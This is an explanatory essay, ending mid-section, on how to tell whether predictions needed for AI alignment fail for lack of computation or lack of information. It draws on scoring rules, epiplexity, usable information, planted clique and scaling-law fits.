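# Which Predictions That AI Alignment Needs Are Limited by Compute and Which by Information

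## Three reasons a prediction can fail

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most of its methods rely on predictions. A company about to release a model needs to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Developers who train a model on human judgements need to know what people want, and usually approach this by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. An AI system that acts in the world, and anyone who checks its plans, must predict what its actions will lead to.

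Whether a bigger predictor would do better depends on why the prediction failed. A predictor here is whatever makes the forecast, whether a person, a statistical formula or a large language model. If the errors come from too little computation, they may shrink as developers build larger models, even if nobody works on them directly. If they come from a fact that nobody wrote down, a larger model with the same records will make the same mistake. If the outcome depends on chance, even the best forecaster can only learn the odds.

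### What a predictor has to work with

A predictor's *information set* consists of its inputs for the case at hand, its past examples, and its background knowledge. Someone predicting a pupil's grades might have survey answers about that pupil (the inputs), the answers and grades of a few thousand others (the examples), and a general idea of how schools work.

The information set limits how accurate any forecast can be. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, explain this by imagining a group of people who look identical in the data. An algorithm will give them all the same forecast, so if their outcomes differ, it will be wrong about some of them. The error of the best possible predictor for a given information set is the *irreducible error*. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines the term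 for a fixed set of input features and distinguishes it from the error caused by considering too narrow a range of prediction rules.

The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because the quantity depends on the information available. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no additional context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a die roll as deterministic given enough microscopic information, and random only relative to a model that ignores such detail. Each is right for the information it assumes. For someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed, 50% is the best possible forecast, but someone who also knows its exact speed and spin at release may be able to do better.

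*Intrinsic noise* is, more narrowly, the variation in the outcome that would remain even if the forecaster knew everything measurable beforehand. Li and Meng (2020), in *A Multi-resolution Theory for Approximating Infinite-p-Zero-n*, argue that no data can establish its size, since any leftover variation might come from a variable that nobody has measured yet. They point out that nobody could disprove even the assumption that the noise is zero. Data can give an upper bound, because the noise cannot exceed the error of the best predictor found so far. Calling an outcome "just noise" is therefore a much larger claim than "our model failed", because it covers everything one might have measured.

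A prediction is *compute-limited* when the available data contain enough information for a better forecast, but the predictor lacks the compute (model size, training or thinking time) to find it. It is *information-limited* when no amount of compute can improve the forecast because the available data lack necessary inputs or examples.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of yes-or-no events usually take the form of probabilities. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the true chance is p and the forecaster answers q, the expected score is

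p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only (q − p)² depends on the forecast q. It is zero when q equals the true probability p, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. The other term, p(1 − p), is the error that remains even for someone who knows p exactly.

*R²* rescales squared error so that it can be compared between tasks. It is the share of the variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's mean squared error to the mean squared error from always predicting the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a predictor that does worse than that scores below 0.

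*Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. If the probability was 0.01, the loss is 6.6 bits. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score, which never exceeds 1.

Developers also minimize log loss when they pretrain a language model, the stage at which the model learns to predict text. In this setting, they call it pretraining loss or log-perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, before any later training to make it a useful assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also notes that compression and prediction are equivalent here,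 because the higher the probability a model gives to the text that follows, the fewer bits it takes to store that text.

### One hidden bit

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and stores the result as a bit, Z. An event will happen with probability 0.9 if Z is 1 and 0.1 if Z is 0. The forecaster knows all this but cannot see Z.

Without Z, the event is as likely as not, so the best forecast is 0.5 and the expected Brier score is 0.25. More calculation cannot improve on that, because nothing in the information set bears on Z. If the forecaster sees Z, the best forecast becomes 0.9 or 0.1, and the expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The 0.16 reduction is the part of the original score that was due to missing information, and the remaining 0.09 is intrinsic noise. The example assumes that this noise is intrinsic, which Li and Meng say data cannot establish. Seeing Z also raises R² from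 0 to 0.64, the most that any predictor of this event can reach, and lowers log loss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

An input can also be partly missing. If the forecaster has a record of Z that is wrong one time in five, the best forecasts are 0.74 and 0.26, and the score is 0.19. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) treats such measurement error as a separate source of error. For the forecaster, it has the same effect as a partly missing input, and a better instrument would remove the added error.

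In the last version, the forecaster receives Z only in encrypted form, together with the public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it quickly takes a private key that the recipient keeps secret. Because Z is a single bit, the encryption must mix in fresh random digits every time. Otherwise the forecaster could encrypt a 0 and a 1 and see which result matches the encrypted Z. With the random digits, finding the match means searching through an enormous number of possible combinations. That search would eventually succeed, so the data do determine Z, and a forecaster with unlimited compute would score 0.09. As long as the encryption is secure, a forecaster with any realistic amount of compute stays at 0.25 or immeasurably close to it. The 0.16 gap, which earlier came from missing information, now comes from limited compute.

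*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted text with a known public key to motivate a measure of information that depends on the observer. It defines the information in an input as the amount by which using that input lowers the log loss of the best forecasting rule the observer can run. For an observer who can run every possible rule, the encrypted bit carries 0.53 bits about the event, the same as Z itself, but it carries practically none for an observer limited to rules that finish in a feasible time.

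A process can also look random for the same reason. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress that a strong generator's output looks truly random to any observer who lacks the seed and has limited computing time. They call the unpredictability that remains for such an observer time-bounded entropy. The existence of strong generators is a conjecture on which modern cryptography depends.

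A forecaster can sometimes overcome a compute limit without more compute. If it is given the private key, which is a few hundred or a few thousand digits long, its score drops to 0.09. In RSA, the encryption scheme that Xu and colleagues mention, the public key already determines the private one, so a forecaster with unlimited compute would learn nothing from it. For a forecaster with limited compute, the private key replaces an infeasible search with a short calculation.

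The score also doesn't show which limit applies. The forecaster with no Z and the one with an encrypted Z both answer 0.5 and score 0.25. Distinguishing the two cases requires an experiment that changes the data or the computation.

### Too few examples

So far the forecaster has known how Z relates to the event, but real predictors have to learn such relations from past cases. Suppose the forecaster sees Z and knows that the event has probability 0.9 for one value of Z and 0.1 for the other, but not which is which. The forecaster has every input, yet the best forecast is again 0.5 and the score is 0.25. One past case, with its Z and its outcome, lowers the best expected score to 0.148. Two lower it to 0.125 and three to 0.106, and with more cases it approaches 0.09.

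Unlimited computation on a single past case still gives 0.148, so a shortage of cases counts as missing information, just as a missing input does. Lundberg and colleagues instead group a shortage of cases with faults in the method as "learning error", and reserve "irreducible" for the error that would remain with an unlimited supply of cases. Their division suits survey design better than the question about bigger predictors, because a faulty method and a shortage of cases need different remedies.

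The source of the examples also matters. A million past outcomes without their values of Z would show that the event happens about half the time, which the forecaster already knew. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a theorem about a similar problem. A hidden bit controls the outcomes in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the bit has no influence. Adding more of the same data never helps, while observations from the region the bit controls soon reveal it.

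Young challenges a common distinction in machine learning between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. A much-cited definition by Kendall and Gal describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Ignorance of the hidden bit is epistemic, but no amount of the usual data explains it away. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on what new data one is allowed to collect. When useful data are rare rather than absent, the uncertainty shrinks, but slowly. By Young's bound, if the noise is 10% and one record in a thousand comes from the right region, a forecaster with 780 records still has at least a quarter of the original gap in log loss.

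Adding examples does not supply missing inputs, as Lundberg and colleagues note, but adding inputs makes the relation harder to learn. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so twenty questions give more than a million. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a new input improves the best forecast only on average. In its example, the known features of a property put the chance of a sale near zero. Learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards 50%, which makes the forecast better founded but less certain.

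### Splitting the error into parts

Li and Meng divide expected error into what would remain with every relevant attribute in hand, the extra error from using only some of the attributes, and the extra error from estimating with a finite sample. They assume that the forecaster always finds the best fit to the sample. Dropping that assumption adds a term for computation:

expected error = noise + missing inputs + too few examples + too little computation

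Under the Brier score each part has an exact meaning. Let Y be the outcome and q the actual forecast. Let m be the chance of the event given everything measurable beforehand, and x the chance given only the inputs at hand, for someone who knows perfectly how inputs and outcomes relate. Let d be the best forecast that unlimited computation could draw from those inputs and the available examples. Then

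E[(Y − q)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − x)²] + E[(x − d)²] + E[(d − q)²]

where E stands for the average over cases, and over the relations between inputs and outcomes that the examples might have come from. No cross terms appear, because x is the average of m over what the inputs leave open, and d is in turn the average of x over what the examples leave open. The terms for noise, missing inputs and too few examples add up to the irreducible error for the predictor's information set. For the hidden bit they come out as follows.

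| Forecaster's situation | Noise | Missing inputs | Too few examples | Too little computation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see Z | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sees Z and knows the rule | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sees Z, has one past case to learn the rule from | 0.09 | 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Has only an encrypted Z, with limited computation | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

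### What a larger predictor can fix

More computation on the same data shrinks only the computation term. Better training methods also act on that term, since they get more out of the same amount of computation. Model size belongs there too, because a trained model has to store what it has learned before anyone asks it a question. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies this situation and measures the loss against a forecaster who still has all the evidence. This separates the uncertainty that remains even with all the evidence from the error caused by information missing from the stored summary. A larger model might have kept a fact from the training data that a small model lost.

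In practice, "scaling" usually means adding data as well as computation. Developers of larger language models tend to train them on more text, which supplies examples and sometimes the missing input itself, if somebody wrote it down. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on one set of code that the company had held out for testing. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the test code stayed the same, the error that disappeared cannot have been noise, and the later models must be predicting things about the code that were predictable all along. But the trend alone cannot show how much of the gain came from computation and how much from additional data.

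Computation can sometimes provide new information. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) deals with forecasting the result of fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. It splits the risk into an intrinsic limit and a part that falls as the computing budget grows. The forecaster uses that budget to run the beginning of the training process and observe how it goes, which gives information that the original data set did not contain. This works because a training run is itself a computation that can be started early. Forecasters have no equivalent way to observe early what a person will think next year.

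Most predictions that matter for alignment have several of these problems at once. For example, a model may have to predict which of two answers to a mathematics question a user will prefer. The same user might choose differently on another day, and this variation is noise if nothing measurable beforehand could predict it. The model's input may not show whether the user is a beginner or a professor, and its training data may include few comparisons from this branch of mathematics. One of the answers may also contain a subtle error that a larger model would detect. Detecting the error would improve the prediction, perhaps by a lot, but the larger model would still lack information about the user's expertise.

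## What more computation can extract from the same data

Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. It equals the lowest average log loss that any forecaster could reach, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. If the forecaster has inputs, the lowest average log loss is the conditional entropy of the outcome given those inputs.

"Any forecaster" includes one with unlimited computation. Conditional entropy therefore covers noise and missing inputs, but leaves out whatever a forecaster loses because the calculation takes too long. It is the same for someone who holds a bit and for someone who holds only its encryption and the public key. A basic theorem of Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality, states that no calculation on an input X can increase the information it carries about an outcome Y:

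I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for every function t

By this measure, decrypting a message adds no information, and neither does proving a theorem from known axioms. A measure that can separate a lack of information from a lack of computation has to account for how much the observer can compute.

### Digits that only look random

No fast test can tell the output of a pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. A test is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length k, such as k² or k³. Trying every seed is not fast, because each extra bit in the seed doubles the work.

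Formally, a generator is pseudorandom if every fast yes-or-no test returns yes almost equally often on the generator's strings and on truly random ones. The difference must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power as the seed's length k grows. The test's designer may know exactly how the generator works, but not the seed. Finzi and colleagues give an everyday example from JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

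It follows that no fast forecaster can predict the generator's next digit noticeably better than by guessing. If one could, it would be right half the time on coin tosses and more often on the generator's output, so counting its correct guesses along a string would tell the two apart. The definition rules out such a test.

A pseudorandom generator that expands a 256-bit seed into a million binary digits has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the Shannon entropy of the whole output is at most 256 bits. A forecaster with unlimited computation could read the first few hundred digits, try every seed until one matched, and predict the rest without error. A fast forecaster has a log loss of about 1 bit per digit, or about a million bits in total. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for a polynomial-time observer, the entropy of an n-digit output differs from n by at most a few bits plus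 a term that is negligible if the generator is strong.

### Randomness and structure for a limited observer

Their definition starts from the problem of sending a data set as briefly as possible. The sender first transmits a forecasting program and then the corrections that the receiver needs to rebuild the data from its forecasts. A more elaborate program takes longer to send but saves on corrections. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues choose the one that minimizes

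|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is its expected log loss on the data X. For the chosen program, the log loss is the time-bounded entropy. The length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit can learn from the data.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting them is a single instruction to give each outcome a 50% chance. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator scores the same. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is low on both measures.

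Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. They record each network's log loss on every new batch before training on it. The level at which the loss settles, multiplied by the size of the data set, estimates the time-bounded entropy. The area between the loss curve and that final level estimates the epiplexity. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 bits per symbol to 2 over a million symbols, the area would be 1.5 million bits. The area is small both for random digits, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once.

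The area method depends on a heuristic argument. A stricter method trains a second network on data that the first one generates and adds up how far their forecasts differ during training. This takes two to ten times as long as the area method. The area estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets alike, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training a model on epiplexity directly would require a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, which neither method provides.

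### Simple rules that a network cannot predict

The cleanest experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

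| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | Maximal | Almost none | Does not improve |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps improving with more computation |

The starting row and the rule determine the result, so the conditional entropy is zero in all three cases. A few lines of code would compute rule 30 exactly, but someone who saw only its flat loss curve could mistake the data for coin tosses. The fact that a model has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

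With rule 54, the researchers also compared networks that had to give the final row directly with networks that wrote out intermediate rows first. At small computing budgets, the direct networks did better. They apparently learned a growing collection of approximate regularities, such as patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the short exact rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be unusual, and think more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

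Another experiment in the same paper shows both limits on one loss curve. The network had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually settled at one bit per hidden cell, which is the information limit, and no further training could lower it. The compute limit shows in how slowly the loss reached that level, since the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network were trying every combination.

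The Lorenz system is a set of three equations often used as an example of chaos. Small differences in its starting state grow until they make long-range forecasts unreliable. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model the starting state to 10 bits of precision and asked it to predict the state far in the future. It did no better than a model that had not seen the starting state. Both models learned the butterfly-shaped region in which the system spends its time, and how often it visits each part. Whether more computation could have located the exact state depends on what the 10 bits mean. If the system started at exactly those rounded values, a sufficiently precise simulation would find the later state. If they are rounded measurements of an unknown starting point, more computation cannot recover the digits lost in rounding.

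### How much is left in ordinary text

For real text nobody knows the conditional entropy, but researchers have fitted formulas to the losses of many trained models. Finzi and colleagues use one from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens (word fragments) D:

loss = 1.69 + (N / 49 million)^−0.339 + (D / 1.49 billion)^−0.285

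For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training a model of unlimited size on the same text would remove only the 0.09 term. Finzi and colleagues derive from formulas of this kind that the structure a model can extract from a fixed data set approaches a limit as computation grows, and that only more data raises this limit.

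The 1.69 figure was extrapolated from one family of networks trained in one way. Part of it might come from structure that such networks cannot learn, as with rule 30, so we cannot infer from it how random text is.

The order of the data also affects how much structure a model extracts. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder. Models trained that way had a higher loss but extracted more structure, and after further training they were better at judging who was ahead in a position. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets.

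### Usable information

Xu and colleagues had proposed their observer-dependent measure, usable information, six years earlier. For an observer who can run a family V of forecasting rules, the usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the lowest expected log loss of any rule in the family V. If V contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's measure. If V contains only linear rules with a fixed, bell-shaped error distribution, the result is R² multiplied by the variance of Y, up to a constant factor. A low R² from a linear regression therefore shows only that linear rules can extract little information about Y from the inputs.

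Computation can increase usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. Usable information also depends on direction, because a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so its input carries far more usable information about its output than the output does about the input. Average usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative in single cases, when the model would have done better without X.

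Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time for running a rule but not the time for finding it. If every message uses the same pair of keys, the family of fast rules includes a program with the private key written into it. The measure counts that program as available even though nobody could feasibly find it from the messages. The objection is serious for predictions by trained models, since most of the computation goes into finding the rule.

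### A gap with numbers: the planted clique

In most real tasks nobody can calculate both limits, but researchers know a good deal about each for the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people know each other. Someone then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. The task is to find the group from the complete list of who knows whom.

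Groups of mutual acquaintances also arise by chance, but they almost never reach 2·log₂n people. For n = 1,000,000 that is 39.9, and the largest chance group will have about 33 members. If the hidden group has 30 members, there are about 40 quadrillion chance groups of the same size, and no amount of computation can tell which group was hidden. A hidden group of 40 is almost certainly the only one of its size, so the list contains enough information to identify it. Checking every possible group of 40 would take about 10¹⁹² steps. Cleverer searches need far fewer steps, but still more than any existing computer could carry out.

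Known fast algorithms can find the hidden group only if it has at least about √n members, which is 1,000 people here. Smaller groups are harder to find because membership has less effect on how many people someone knows. A typical person knows 500,000 others, give or take 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 40 adds about 20 acquaintances, too few to stand out from that variation. Belonging to a group of 1,000 adds about 500, and a method that analyses all the links together can then find the members. For groups of between roughly 40 and 1,000 people, the problem is compute-limited. It is widely believed, but not proven, that no fast algorithm exists for this range.

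For some tasks, either more data or more computation can fix the same failure. Finzi and colleagues cite a result by Berthet and Rigollet about detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables. Slow procedures can detect it from the smallest number of samples that contains enough information, but any fast procedure needs more, assuming that certain problems are as hard as they seem. Raz proved that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many examples to solve a problem called parity, which involves working out which digits of a string count towards an even-or-odd total.

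### Knowledge from computation alone

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. Given only those rules and no human games, DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and stored what it learned in a network with tens of millions of parameters. In Shannon's terms it gained no information, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by examining every continuation, but its running time would grow exponentially with the size of the board. Self-play finds good approximations to the best moves with a feasible amount of computation.

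Proof search is similar. The axioms settle which statements have proofs, but finding a proof may require an enormous search. Once somebody has found it, a reader with little computation can check it and build on the theorem. In both cases the computer can check its own results without new observations, because the rules of chess determine who won and the rules of logic determine whether a step is valid.

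A model can also learn things from a simulator that it could not have calculated by itself. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a deterministic simulator of financial crises. A risk model that receives only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to learn. If it also receives the simulator's code, there can be far less left to learn.

This knowledge covers only what the rules or the code describe. Self-play can reveal a strong reply to an opening, but not that a particular opponent plays badly when tired. If a crisis simulator rests on a false assumption about banks, a system trained on it will learn that assumption too.

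### How far intelligence can stretch scarce data

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people use only a tiny part of the information they receive. He tells a story in which stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. A civilization much cleverer than ours receives a grid of 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half, then two more at ten-year intervals. By the third grid, its physicists have worked out much of the physics of the five-dimensional world the grids depict. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would treat general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics.

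Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But 40 bits could single out one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses, and a few video frames contain millions of bits.

Critics reply that the bits have to be about the right thing. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

For a webcam the last ratio is practically 1, and more thinking cannot change that. Even Newtonian attraction is invisible between two apples. It would move two 100-gram apples half a metre apart by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. Relativity's departures from Newton are even harder to detect. Astronomers found one of them in Mercury's orbit, as a drift of 43 arcseconds per century. One critic also pointed out that a computer-generated apple can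 look just like a real one, even though the code that drew it contains neither theory.

If the laws of physics are short, a powerful reasoner might still write down general relativity as one of many candidates and find that the frames do not rule it out. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders read the passage as making this weaker claim, which is plausible because Riemann invented the necessary geometry long before Einstein used it. But the hypothesis would then come from mathematics, and the frames of the apple would provide little evidence for it over its rivals.

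The argument also assumes a great deal of computation. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight and needs infinite computing power. In a debate about the story, one critic noted that a very compact program for drawing three-dimensional scenes takes about 64 bytes. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, blind search would cover all programs only up to about 45 bytes long. Scientists do far better than blind search, and an AI system might do better still. But the results on pseudorandomness show that smarter search cannot work for all data. If the aliens had used a secure cipher, a civilization with any realistic amount of computation would have seen only noise. Their actual message was highly repetitive, which makes it more like rule 54 than rule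 30.

### If data and computation were free

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) assumes unlimited data and computation to identify which parts of alignment would still be hard with perfect forecasts. Data and computation are both growing quickly, so Wentworth treats them as plentiful, and accurate prediction as well. He compares this to planning a road trip, where nobody starts with the petrol stations because they are everywhere. The main problem that remains is specifying what the system should do. For example, a model that tracks every molecule in a forest has no label for "tree", let alone for "what the owner of the forest wants".

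A commenter objected that some failures might appear only with unlimited computation, for example because Solomonoff induction has its own problems. Wentworth replied that nobody has to use it. Removing a constraint cannot make a problem harder, because every solution to the original problem still works. If researchers cannot solve a problem even with unlimited resources, it is probably hard.

That reasoning is sound, but it does not work in reverse. Unlimited computation would make it trivial to break a cipher or find a hidden group of 40, yet both remain infeasible in practice. Growth in computing power makes a prediction feasible only if that growth can supply the computation the prediction requires. Some predictions that alignment needs could therefore stay hard even though they would drop off Wentworth's list.

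The argument is weaker where it assumes that data are readily available. Solomonoff induction would give the best forecasts for a given data set, so it would remove only the error caused by too little computation. Wentworth acknowledges that in ordinary machine-learning work the necessary data are rarely "just sitting there". For example, more internet text would not include the reasons a user never wrote down.

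The formal results don't address Wentworth's main point. Entropy, epiplexity and usable information all measure how well an observer can predict a given outcome, and somebody has to choose that outcome first. Developers could try to leave part of the choice to the predictor by asking it what a person would approve of after careful thought. They would still have to specify which person, under what conditions and with what information.

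## How to test what limits a prediction task

For the hidden bit and the planted clique, a researcher can work out on paper whether computation or information is the limit. For most real tasks this is impossible, so the researcher has to run experiments. The table lists five tests in the order to run them. Each test scores the predictor on cases it has not seen. The "floor" is the irreducible error, and the *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach when outcomes vary from one repeat to the next.

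| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the data fixed and enlarge the predictor, or let it think for longer | The score improves | The original predictor was at least partly compute-limited |
| | The score stays flat | More computation of this kind does not help at these sizes, though the data may still contain a better forecast |
| 2. Keep the predictor fixed and add inputs or examples | The score improves | Information was missing, unless the predictor could have calculated the addition from what it already had |
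| | The score stays flat | The addition is irrelevant, redundant or too hard for this predictor to use |
| 3. Repeat the outcome | Repeats disagree | The amount of disagreement gives an estimate of the noise ceiling |
| | Repeats agree | Something that stayed fixed determines the outcome, whether or not the predictor can see it |
| 4. Give unlike methods the same data | Their forecasts differ | At least one method falls short of the best forecast |
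| | Their forecasts agree | They may have reached the floor, or they may share a blind spot |
| 5. Try the method in a simulator with a known floor | It reaches the floor | A flat curve on similar real data is better evidence that information is missing |
| | It stops above the floor | A flat curve from this method is weak evidence of anything |

### More computation, then more data

If a larger network trained on the same records predicts new cases better, the records must have contained enough information for the better forecast. One clear improvement is therefore enough to show that the smaller network was limited by compute. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that information is the limit, because a task can be limited by compute and still produce a flat curve, as rule 30 did.

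Giving one model more inference compute is a better way to keep the data fixed than replacing it with its successor, which has usually been trained on more text as well. The test also has to exclude search engines, which would bring in new information.

The next step is to keep the same predictor and give it new inputs. This needs a control, because a predictor with more inputs can also fit more accidental patterns. The researcher can shuffle the new values across cases and train the predictor again. If only the real values improve the score, the predictor is using information in them.

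Even then, the predictor may have lacked computation, as with the private key in the encrypted-bit example. Worked solutions, summaries and hints can have the same effect, because they look like new information but a predictor with more computation could have produced them itself. The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who added the encrypted bit without the key would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the bit had nothing to do with the outcome.

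### Repeating the outcome

To find out how much of the error is noise, researchers have to repeat the process that produces the outcome, for example by running a program again, asking the same person the same question again, or drawing another answer from the same model. If an event has probability p, two independent repeats disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The lowest expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so half the rate of disagreement estimates the noise. For numerical outcomes, the estimate is half the average squared difference between two repeats.

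If the machine from the hidden-bit example keeps the same Z and draws the event again, the two draws disagree 18% of the time. The noise is half that rate, 0.09, which gives the noise ceiling of 0.64 in R². With 100 such pairs, the noise estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. But if the machine also draws a new Z for every repeat, half the pairs disagree and the noise appears to be 0.25.

The estimate therefore depends on what the repeats hold fixed. It treats anything that changes between repeats as noise, even if somebody could have measured it, and anything that stays the same as predictable, even if no predictor has access to it. Agreement between raters provides a ceiling of this kind for human preferences. Nobody can rerun an election or a childhood, so the noise ceiling for such outcomes has to come from indirect evidence.

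### Comparing unlike methods

For a given information set, only one forecast minimizes the expected Brier score. Two methods that have both reached the floor must therefore give the same probability in practically every case. If two methods score equally well but give different forecasts, both fall short of the floor, and their average will do better. For forecasts a and b of an outcome Y,

E[(Y − (a + b)/2)²] = ½E[(Y − a)²] + ½E[(Y − b)²] − ¼E[(a − b)²]

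If both methods score 0.20 and their forecasts typically differ by 0.2, averaging their forecasts gives a score of 0.19. This is one of the easiest checks to run because the improvement requires no data collection.

Agreement between different kinds of model is harder to interpret. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that start from blanked-out text and fill it in over several rounds, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. The two kinds have similar scaling exponents, so the best model size and the best amount of text grow at similar rates as the computing budget grows. For a given budget, though, the paper recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text for diffusion models as the Chinchilla law does for ordinary ones, with a correspondingly smaller model. The similar rates could reflect a property of text itself, but both kinds are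 neural networks and may share weaknesses. Even if the two kinds' prediction errors fall at the same rate, they can still end at different levels.

### Rehearsing where the floor is known

A simulator lets a researcher check whether a particular method's error levels off at the lowest possible value or above it. In Finzi and colleagues' experiments with rule 30, the network reached that minimum when predicting four steps with some cells hidden, but stayed far above it when predicting 48 steps. If a similar network levels off on real data, the researcher has to judge which of these two cases the task resembles.

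Researchers can test their analysis in the same way, by generating artificial training runs from a formula with a floor they have chosen, adding some noise, and checking whether their fitting procedure recovers that floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines biases in one way of fitting scaling laws, assuming the true formula is known, while noting that rival formulas exist. A procedure that passes this kind of test may still go wrong on real training runs if they follow a different formula.

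### Fitting a floor to a curve

The most common way to estimate a floor for language models is to train many of them and extrapolate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla law, fits

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, and the other constants determine how quickly the loss falls with the number of parameters N and training tokens D. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the published values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

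1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 nats

With the exponents Finzi and colleagues use, 0.339 and 0.285, the total is 1.92. The difference comes only from rounding, but it is nearly a quarter of the model-size term.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found larger problems. They reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants did not fit the data well, partly because the original optimizer had stopped too early and partly because the constants had been rounded. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, while the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The new fit put E at about 1.82. For a model with a loss of 1.94, this roughly halves the loss that further scaling could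 remove, from 0.25 to 0.12.

A floor is hard to estimate because it lies outside the range of the data. Consider two curves, where x is computation relative to the smallest run:

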